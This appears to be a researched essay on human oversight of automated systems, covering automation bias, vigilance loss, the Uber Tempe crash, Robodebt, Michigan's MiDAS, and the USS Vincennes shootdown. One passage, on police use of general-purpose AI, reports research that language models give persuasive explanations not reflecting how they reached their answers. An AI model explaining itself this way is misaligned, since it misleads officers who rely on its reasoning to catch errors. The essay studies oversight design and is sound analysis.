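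This finding is a problem for anyone who wants approval to make up for a machine's weaknesses, because approval helps less as the machine improves. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53, and the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few experimenters test the AI by itself. The papers also had to pass peer review first, so many tested models that are now well behind the best.

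Neither analysis settles whether approval reduces harm. A standardised score counts errors in either direction the same, so it can't show whether a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy still stops enough disasters to be worth having. Experimenters would have to report *h* and *f* separately to show that, because the two rates can't be recovered from a pooled *g*.

Reviewers may also perform worse as the machine improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters judged résumés with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI read less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. If that holds generally, reducing *e* may also reduce *h*, so a designer who improves a system cannot assume that its human check will work as well as before.

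### Why the child-welfare screeners did better

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a computer has given them a score from 1 to 20 that uses public records to estimate how likely the child is to come to harm. The county later discovered that a fault had been putting wrong inputs into the calculation, often zeros in place of records. The fault created an experiment that would have been unethical to set up on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked how workers had responded to the wrong ones, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

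The workers had noticed many of the wrong scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in nearly 60% of the cases where it was too low and in about 30% of the others. Among reports that should have had the highest risk label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' decisions support the workers' judgment. In the same 11-to-15 range, more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

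Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. The tool labelled the riskiest reports "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's consent to drop one. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label, and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. So they rejected 43% of the false labels, but also at least about a quarter of the correct ones if the two groups were of similar size. Some of those rejections were probably right, since the score was never meant to decide a case alone. Even so, the difference between 57% and 66% is modest. The evidence that humans catch the machine's errors is much stronger for children the tool overlooked than for families it wrongly flagged.

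De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions, but they suggest what helped workers catch wrong scores. The workers heard the call itself, and they had the access and time to check the underlying records, which were still correct when the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a case without it. The screen showed only a score, with no explanation. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to open the records.

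Access to better information can't be enough by itself, because Skitka's students also had perfectly accurate gauges in plain view. But they were steering with a joystick while the aid gave instructions, and glancing at the prompt was the quickest way to get on with the job. The hotline workers already had to read the case as their main task, and the score was added to that.

A randomised trial has since tested a similar tool in a different county, on 4,681 cases (Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?*, 2025). Teams of about five social workers could see the score for some families but not for others. They looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in the families with a visible score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, but the teams investigated no more families overall and did not simply pick those with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings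 suggest that, with the score, the teams no longer had to search through a family's history and could discuss what had recently changed.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided by itself, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how well it could have done, and concluded that the workers with the score probably beat it. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, but it is an exception to the average in both of Vaccaro's analyses. The teams met on the next weekday morning after a report came in, so they had hours to decide, like the judge at sentencing and unlike the officer deciding about the rocket. They checked the algorithm well even though a mistake could cost a child's life.

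### What monitoring does to the monitor

An approver has to act each time the machine proposes something, but a person on the loop may have nothing to do for hours. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and flight decks, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She relied on experiments by Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a display for rare signals. This decline is usually called loss of vigilance.

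An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as Bainbridge observed. The deeper problem, she argued, is that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions in real time. She called this "an impossible task", in which the monitor can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

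A monitor who notices a fault may then have to take over. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a year watching may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators in manually run plants used to come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer gets no such preparation. The automation may also have hidden the problem by correcting for it until it could correct no further, so the problem may already be severe when the person takes over. Bainbridge concluded that the systems that fail least may need the most operator training.

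For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost, rather than a quicker or better-trained human. If engineers could not provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. On this view, grave stakes are a reason for more dependable automation when a human has no time to act.

Rare mistakes are harder to catch, for approvers as well as monitors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Like approvers, they had to give an answer for every picture, but they had learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and stopped looking sooner. A clerk who approves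 refunds from very accurate software is in much the same position.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how people take over from a failed system in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their subjects made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, until it failed. People who had been relying on it then took longer to decide than people who had been working by hand. They also had less situation awareness, meaning they understood less of what was going on and what it implied. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working out answers to watching the system produce them, and found that people lost less awareness when they kept more control over the decisions.

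*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber that complicates the lesson. People performed best in normal operation when the computer carried out the actions for them, but they recovered worst from a failure after working that way. A designer who judges a system by its performance in normal operation will therefore choose the version that leaves operators least able to cope when it fails.

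In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments to test whether this trade-off is general, and found that it mostly is. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely once the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. For example, an officer whose radar computer marks an object as a probable rocket still has a judgment to make, but has much less reason to think about the object if the computer also picks the response.

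### Taking back the wheel

When an automated car can no longer cope, it sounds a takeover request, and the driver has to look up, understand the road and steer. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers first responded after just under three seconds on average. Regaining control may take much longer. Schwarz, in a paper for a vehicle-safety conference, cites data suggesting that a driver who has left most of the work to the car may take about 15 seconds to get it back under control, and as many as 40 before it is running steadily.

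At 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary, which made her a human on the loop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

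The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It predicted a collision only when 1.2 seconds were left. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before the car could respond, because they worried that false alarms would make it brake hard needlessly. The car therefore sounded its warning and began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The engineers had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

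The employee had spent much of the drive looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked after it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The distances make this plausible. At 43 miles an hour the car covered about 19 metres a second, so it was more than 100 metres away when its sensors first detected Herzberg. A driver who reacted in a second and a half and braked hard could have stopped in about 55 metres.

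5.6 seconds was enough for a driver already watching the road, but far too little for one who first had to find out what was happening. How much time a person needs depends on what they were doing just before, as well as on the situation. The car's warning was useless to either kind of driver and served only as a record that the system had handed over control.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and managers seldom looked at the recordings from the camera facing the driver. Mackworth's and Bainbridge's work had made it foreseeable that a lone employee would lose concentration on a familiar route at night. Putting the phone away would have helped a lot,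 but watching an almost reliable car for hours would still not have been easy.

### Approval against veto

Most of this research compares people who have automation with people who don't. Very little of it compares the same people on the same task, once with approval and once with a veto. In aviation, approval is called "management by consent" and a veto is called "management by exception".

Olson and Sarter (2000), in *Automation Management Strategies*, surveyed airline pilots about whether automation should wait for their consent or act on its own. The pilots generally preferred consent because it kept them in control, but were more willing to let the automation act on its own when they were busy, short of time, or dealing with an unimportant task. Their preference for consent on important tasks matches the popular rule that higher stakes require tighter human control, while their exception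 for time pressure matches the views of the rule's critics. These preferences conflict when a task is both important and urgent. The survey also recorded only what pilots wanted, which may differ from what works.

The same two researchers then tested consent in a simulator for *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001). Pilots flew a series of descents in which an instruction from air traffic control conflicted with the flight plan, or the automation was about to carry it out in the wrong way. The pilots had to agree before the automation acted. They often agreed without noticing the problem, and did so more under time pressure. They were especially likely to miss cases where the automation was going to do more than they had asked, which an approver can't always see from the proposal.

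*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) directly compared manual control, a computer that needed human consent, and a computer that went ahead unless the human objected. Twelve people used all three to supervise one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The computer's advice was always right for half of the participants and right 95% of the time for the other half, and none of them knew which group they were in.

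Performance was clearly better with consent than with manual control or the veto. This is weak support for the assumption in the refund example that a compulsory click makes people look. Only six people saw any wrong advice, and people's ratings of workload, awareness and trust depended on how many drones they had and how reliable the advice was. The participants also had time to answer the computer's requests, so the experiment doesn't show that consent would still be better if they had only three seconds to answer before silence counted as refusal.

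The claim that approvers catch more errors than people with a veto is reasonable but has had little testing. The refund case, where the clerk catches 60% of wrong refunds when approving and the monitor catches 20%, may overstate the difference. If the monitor vetoed only slightly more of them, 27% instead of 20%, the veto would work as well as approval overall.

### What helps

Asking people for their own judgment before they see the machine's reduces blind agreement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this and other ways of making people stop and think, in a task where an AI suggested healthier ingredients for a meal. People followed fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI only explained itself, but they disliked the designs that helped most. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), veterinary radiologists who recorded their own reading first were less likely to agree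 with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, because they had become attached to their answers. In the model's terms, the method raises both *h* and *f*, so it suits decisions where blocking a good action does little harm. It also takes time that an officer facing a rocket doesn't have.

Planted errors are another way to keep reviewers alert. Airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray pictures of real bags. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that searchers got better at finding rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback, but they also raised more false alarms. Bainbridge warned that if managers make the computer itself fail more often, operators will stop trusting it and do the work twice. She cited a study in which computer help had made performance worse for this reason. A test item avoids most of that risk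 if it can never take effect and the reviewer learns about it straight away, though it still takes up some of the reviewer's attention.

Telling people to be careful achieves little. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some participants that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and explained automation bias to a third group. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which made no difference. Of the six wrong instructions, participants followed an average of 3.8 if told that they could verify, 3.3 if told that they must, and 2.6 if they had learned about the bias. Even this last group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the measures helped people notice events that the aid had failed to announce.

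In the same experiment, half of the pilots had a second person beside them who was told to help watch the instruments. The pairs made as many errors as people working alone. In the launch example, a second officer doesn't help if both officers always make the same mistakes, and Skitka's pairs came close to that. They shared a screen and an aid, and each may have left some of the checking to the other.

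Results on accountability conflict. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors when they knew they would have to justify their performance. Mosier and colleagues imposed similar demands on professional pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully. Perhaps professionals already feel so accountable that outside demands add little. A rule that names someone responsible for each approval may be useful in court without making that person better at spotting errors.

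There is stronger evidence for cutting the reviewer's other work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people watch an automated engine monitor while they also steered and managed fuel. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it varied. People with nothing else to do caught nearly all of them, at least over the short sessions of an experiment. These results are consistent with Mackworth's finding that watchers got worse with time. They suggest that when a company gives its monitors other duties to fill the quiet hours, the monitors get more done but watch less closely.

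The newest evidence favors dividing the work over having a person check the machine's decisions. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) found that people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task than when both tackled the same decision. Vaccaro and colleagues had guessed this in 2024, when only three of the 106 experiments they reviewed had tried dividing the work. The 2026 result is a correlation across very different studies, so it could reflect the kinds of task that are easy to divide. But it is consistent with the design of Cummings and Guerlain's Tomahawk display. The computer searched for missiles that could reach the target and left the operator to pick one, so the operator could not do the job by simply agreeing with the computer.

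## Are errors in routine services really visible and reversible?

People who check a machine's work miss many of its mistakes, so it matters whether someone later notices and corrects the ones they miss. In the Modern War Institute article, Santoro assumes that this happens in routine services. In some services it does, but benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, and years passed before anyone corrected the errors.

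### Disputed card payments

Card payments come close to what Santoro has in mind. A bank's software accepts or declines each purchase in moments, without a person's approval. If it declines a genuine purchase, the customer finds out at the till and can ring the bank or use another card. If it accepts a thief's purchase, the cardholder sees an unfamiliar charge on the statement and disputes it. The bank can then take the money back from the shop unless the shop shows that the sale was genuine.

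People undo an error only if they notice it, can complain, find someone who believes the complaint, and get back what the error took. Even if each step succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, people undo only 41% of errors. Card disputes do well on all four steps. The statement lists every charge, the bank's phone number is on the card, the bank has its own record of the purchase, and the loss is usually only money. Some people never read their statements, and a declined card can strand a traveller, but most mistakes are easy to fix.

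A service like this hardly needs a person to approve each payment. In the refund example, approval went from the best arrangement to the worst once the shop could recover half of its fraud losses. Visible and reversible errors are therefore a better reason to let a system act and correct it afterwards than to make it wait for approval. Santoro's other point, that delay does little harm in such services, does favour approval.

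### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated process, now known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid social security benefits. Those benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The process spread that income evenly across the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported at the time, and treated any gap as a possible overpayment.

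Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 each, so the student appears to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia held that ministers and senior officials should have seen the problem, because many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who advised the later public inquiry, explains that averaging suited students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

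Before Robodebt, staff investigated these discrepancies themselves, as the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), described in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. Matching tax and benefit records turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. They could require employers to supply pay records. Under the new system, the department planned about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. It stopped asking employers and left people to find their own payslips, sometimes from several years earlier. If someone didn't reply or left gaps, the software filled in the average.

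*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) reports that the public inquiry, a Royal Commission, found "no meaningful human intervention" when the automated system calculated debts and notified people. Yet a human in the loop may not have prevented the disaster. According to Glenn, staff worked through 100,000 discrepancies in the scheme's first year by manually applying the approach that the software was being built to automate. An officer who approves a debt because the average points to one repeats the mistake. Losing the enquiry to the employer mattered more, because the employer could supply a fact that the tax record lacked. The child-welfare screeners who caught wrong scores could likewise open the underlying records.

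Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives a wider count of 794,000 false debts raised against 526,000 people.

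No single error rate describes the scheme. The government had no proper legal basis for any debt calculated only by averaging, but some of the people concerned did owe money. The 2026 settlement has a category for those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the sum the government had taken. Glenn found that about 20% of cases ended with no debt after the person made contact. He objected to calling this an error rate because the old manual process had produced a similar figure.

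The error was visible for most of the time that Robodebt ran, but the people who saw it most clearly had no power to stop the scheme. Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Many people who received a demand could tell that it was wrong. By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Tribunals rejected averaging in case after case. Yet the government kept the scheme going until November 2019, more than four years after it started.

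The government had refunded A$707.9 million by the time of the first settlement, which added A$112 million in 2021. The second settlement provides up to A$548.5 million more. Beach expects the last individual claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. But he wrote that there were many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, and that no sum could be adequate. Others told the court in 2021 of the shame of being branded "welfare cheats".

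### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system cost $47 million and was meant partly to replace jobs, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello state UIA is lousy at detecting fraud and answering calls*, an article in a union publication. MiDAS issued fraud accusations, which are more serious than notices that people owe money. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) reports that the accused faced stiff penalties and aggressive collection.

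*Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press story carried by Government Technology, reports that agency records obtained by the newspaper point to a major fault in how MiDAS imported data. Because of the fault, the system often accused people of fraud without having all the information it needed to decide whether they had committed it. MiDAS ran for almost two years without active human oversight. According to a Guardian article quoted by Boing Boing (2016), the agency began requiring staff to review fraud findings before issuing them only in the run-up to a critical report by the state auditor.

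MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). More than 20,000 people had been falsely accused in the reviewed cases, which implies that the state had reviewed about 22,000 cases, fewer than half of the total. The error rate among the rest is uncertain.

With so many wrong findings, even a very poor approver would have been useful. If the harms were in the same proportion as in the refund example, an approver who blocked 5% of correct accusations would have reduced expected harm by catching just one false accusation in 600. But an approver who saw only the same incomplete data, and was inclined to trust it because of automation bias, might have caught few of the errors.

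The people accused could appeal, and the results should have alarmed the agency. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Innocent people have more reason to appeal, but that hardly explains a failure rate of 92%. The agency had also failed to notify people properly in 2014, so many missed the deadline to appeal. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Some people took time off work for a hearing and learned when they arrived that the case had been dismissed.

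The auditor's findings came out in February 2016. The state's review of the fraud cases came out that December, more than three years after MiDAS started. By then, many of those falsely accused had lost part of their wages to the state or gone bankrupt, according to Michigan Building Trades, and refunding the wages doesn't undo a bankruptcy.

### How small debts become a large harm

The average Robodebt was about A$4,100 per person, a trivial sum for a national government. A procedure that rates stakes one decision at a time, like Kandikatla and Radeljić's grid, could easily treat a single debt as minor. But all of the debts came from one rule, and the decision to adopt it affected hundreds of thousands of people. Officers who judge cases individually also make mistakes, but their mistakes vary.

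Manual work also limits how fast harm can spread. At 20,000 investigations a year, the old process would have taken more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. Requiring approval can limit the damage even if approvers are bad at spotting errors, because it slows the system down and gives others time to notice them. The simple model leaves out this benefit because it counts delay only as a harm.

A debt that is small to the agency can be very large to the person who receives it. The Federal Court of Australia found that many people who received a Robodebt could not easily afford to pay it. A debt of A$4,100 may be several months' rent. The government took repayments out of later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. An official deciding how closely to check such debts would need to judge the stakes by the possible harm to the debtor, because the agency loses little when it makes a mistake.

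The agency could appear to gain from its mistakes. A fraudulent card payment costs the bank or the shop money, so both have reason to look for it, whereas a false Robodebt brought money in. The budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and a debt that someone paid without owing it would have looked like part of that saving.

Debtors also had a much harder time getting errors corrected than cardholders did. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* reports that the letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so people could not tell whether it was wrong. Those who suspected a mistake needed old payslips to prove it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some people were too distressed or unwell to respond, and how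 the markers on their files that should have protected them often lapsed.

For these reasons, counting complaints is a poor way to measure errors. Glenn's office recorded 241 complaints about Robodebts between November 2016 and January 2017. The department sent debt notices under the automated system to 126,571 people during 2016. The periods don't match exactly, and people could complain elsewhere, but an official who looked only at the Ombudsman's figures might have concluded that about 99.8% of recipients were satisfied.

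### When AI does the analysis itself

Anyone with a set of payslips could redo Robodebt's arithmetic. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that checking is much harder when police use general-purpose AI, which is built on large language models and will attempt almost any task a user describes. A narrow tool, such as one that scores the risk of reoffending, gives an officer a single number with a known error rate, and the officer adds context the tool lacks. A general-purpose system instead produces the summary or assessment the officer would otherwise write. To find its mistakes, the officer has to work out the right answer independently, which takes the time the system was supposed to save.

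The system's own explanation may not help. Relins and Birks cite research showing that language models can give persuasive explanations that don't reflect how they produced their answers. An officer who reads such an explanation carefully may become more confident in the answer without knowing any more about how it was produced.

Relins and Birks also doubt that a police force can sort uses of AI into high and low stakes. A supervisor may rely on a summary of an incident report to decide whether someone is in danger, even though writing the summary seems like clerical work. Software that sorts incoming reports may consistently give low priority to a type of crime that mostly affects one group. An error like this is a missed action, and it may be even less visible than a false debt, because a person with a false debt gets a letter, while a victim whose report is far down the queue may know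 only that nobody came. Santoro's example of routine policing is therefore doubtful.

Their argument is conceptual, and it goes too far in treating verification as repeating the whole task. If a summary mentions a blue car, an officer can look for the car in the witness's statement within seconds. Finding omissions is harder because the officer must read the whole statement. But a force could have officers write one summary in fifty from scratch and compare it with the AI's version. This would take about 2% of the work of writing every summary by hand and give a rough idea of how often the system omits something important. Relins and Birks rightly point out that there is no agreed standard for a correct summary, so the error rate would be imprecise, but two officers who disagree about wording will usually agree that a summary should have mentioned a death threat.

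They recommend pausing the use of general-purpose AI in police operations until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for specific police tasks. Even then, they would prefer a narrow tool where one can do the job.

### Case checks, appeals, samples and audits

Besides checking every case before the system acts, people can oversee it by examining contested decisions, a random sample of decisions, or the system's rules and data. The table compares how these methods worked, or would probably have worked, in the two failures.

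| Method | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Check each case before acting | would have worked if officers had obtained actual pay records | would have worked if staff had the missing data |
| Hear appeals | tribunals rejected averaging, but the scheme continued | judges overturned most fraud findings, but slowly |
| Check a random sample | would have revealed the gap between average and actual pay | would have revealed the fault within weeks |
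| Audit the rules and data | lawyers saw the problem in 2014, but a 2017 review did not | the state auditor exposed the failure in 2016 |

A random sample takes little work to check and doesn't depend on who complains. If 5% of an agency's decisions are wrong, checking 59 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. With MiDAS, 20 fraud findings would have been plenty, since about 19 of them would have been wrong. Rare errors require much larger samples. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, the agency needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance of finding one. Sampling also catches errors only after the decisions have taken effect, unless the agency holds them back until it has checked the sample.

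The checker needs better information than the system had. Someone who checked a sample of Robodebts against the averaging formula would have found the arithmetic correct. Glenn's review had a similar weakness. He concluded that the debts were accurate based on the information available to the department, and he concentrated on making the system easier to use and the letters clearer. He did warn that averaging could overstate debts, but did not conclude that it was unlawful. The reviewers were not entirely to blame. Beach recounts the Royal Commission's finding that deception involving the Department of Social Services lay behind an Ombudsman's report on the scheme.

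Appeals work best when an error affects one person. An appeal, or the human review that some data-protection laws provide for, can restore that person's money, but the rule that caused the error may stay in force for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that officials alert senior staff to significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal publish them. Carney argues that Australia's reforms have since restored adequate ways for individuals to challenge automated decisions, but have neglected measures against errors that affect many people at once.

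One lawyer, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". On automation, however, the Commission recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, published rules that independent experts can examine, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. None of these recommendations requires a person to approve each decision. The government agreed to consider a legal framework and an audit agency, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

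An audit agency would still need someone to act on what it found. A rule could instead suspend a system automatically when too many sampled decisions are wrong or too many appeals succeed. This would suit debt collection, where the system can safely stop sending letters. Some of the discrepancies that Robodebt pursued dated from 2010–11, so a delay of a few more months would have done little harm.

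## What has happened when people had only seconds or minutes to decide?

A captain who may be under attack has minutes at most to decide, and a pilot on a collision course has seconds. Santoro expects human checks to fail under this kind of time pressure. Official inquiries have reconstructed several such cases, two of them almost second by second.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, which combines a long-range radar with computers and displays, tracked the airliner correctly from take-off until the missiles hit. The captain, Will Rogers, was in the loop because he had to turn a firing key himself.

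The timeline below comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), which compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Times are in UTC and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | Airliner's position in the ship's data | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, just after take-off | labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
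| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | reported a military transponder code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | told the task force commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | held fire on Rogers's decision |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | began reporting, late in this minute, that the aircraft was descending |
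| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | fired two missiles |

Rogers was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was heeling in a hard turn at 30 knots so that the other could fire. The airliner had left 27 minutes late from an airport that Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and there were intelligence reports of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

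The F-14 report came from an operator's mistake. To read an aircraft's transponder code, he had to point a listening window at the aircraft and move it by hand as the aircraft flew. He left the window near the airport for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far. Aegis itself never linked a military code to the airliner.

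The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The sailor who coordinated tactical information called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The investigators thought he might have confused its altitude with its distance, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking his console, which would have shown the true altitude at once. Rogers was using a large screen that could not display altitude.

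How long Rogers had to decide depends on when one starts counting. Aegis detected the airliner about seven minutes before he decided to fire, and he knew about a possible threat for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, judged that Rogers really had under a minute, because he was busy with the gunboats until the aircraft was within ten miles. His advisers had time to find the error, since looking at a console takes a few seconds, but their attention was elsewhere and they had no reason to doubt a colleague.

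The approval step did some good at first. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles, and his air-threat adviser asked to do so, but he waited because the ship had detected none of the radar signals a fighter might give off. The delay gave him about another minute and a half. Waiting helps an approver only if it brings better information than they already have, and the new information that reached Rogers in that time was the false report that the aircraft was descending.

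The ship also sent nine radio warnings and got no answer, which Rogers took as a sign of hostility. Five went out on a military frequency. The airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civilian emergency frequency, and the investigators found the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

#### Two second opinions

Two other commanders also assessed the aircraft. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who led the task force from another ship, agreed that Vincennes should fire if the aircraft ignored a warning. He was in effect a second approver, but he could not have caught the error because he had no usable live data link and relied on Vincennes's own report that it faced an F-14.

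The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet on his own ship's radar and judged that it was not a threat. He considered its course past his ship, the absence of radar signals from it, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and how aircraft in the area usually behaved. Two of his crew thought it was a pilgrimage flight. His judgment was easier than Rogers's, because the aircraft was not heading for Sides and nobody was shooting at him. But a rule that made Rogers consult a ship with independent data would have been more useful than the admiral's consent, provided that someone could answer in time.

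There was doubt aboard Vincennes too. Around 06:51 one officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard, and the reports of an F-14 continued.

#### Would Aegis have decided better by itself?

The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Aegis had accurate measurements, but it could not identify the type of aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out. Putting the machine in charge would therefore not necessarily have saved the airliner. A system programmed to fire at any contact that was assumed hostile, closing and silent would also have shot it down, perhaps at 20 miles, where Rogers held back.

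The reviewers also disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted this because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He thought Rogers would have had to treat the contact as hostile even without the F-14 report. If Crowe was right, better data would not have saved the airliner unless the Navy also changed what counted as a threat.

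These men were all American officers judging an American ship, and they had neither the airliner's flight recorders nor its wreckage. They cleared everyone aboard the ship of culpable conduct, and Crowe assigned Iran the principal responsibility. Their reconstruction of events from the data tapes is more trustworthy than their judgment of who was to blame.

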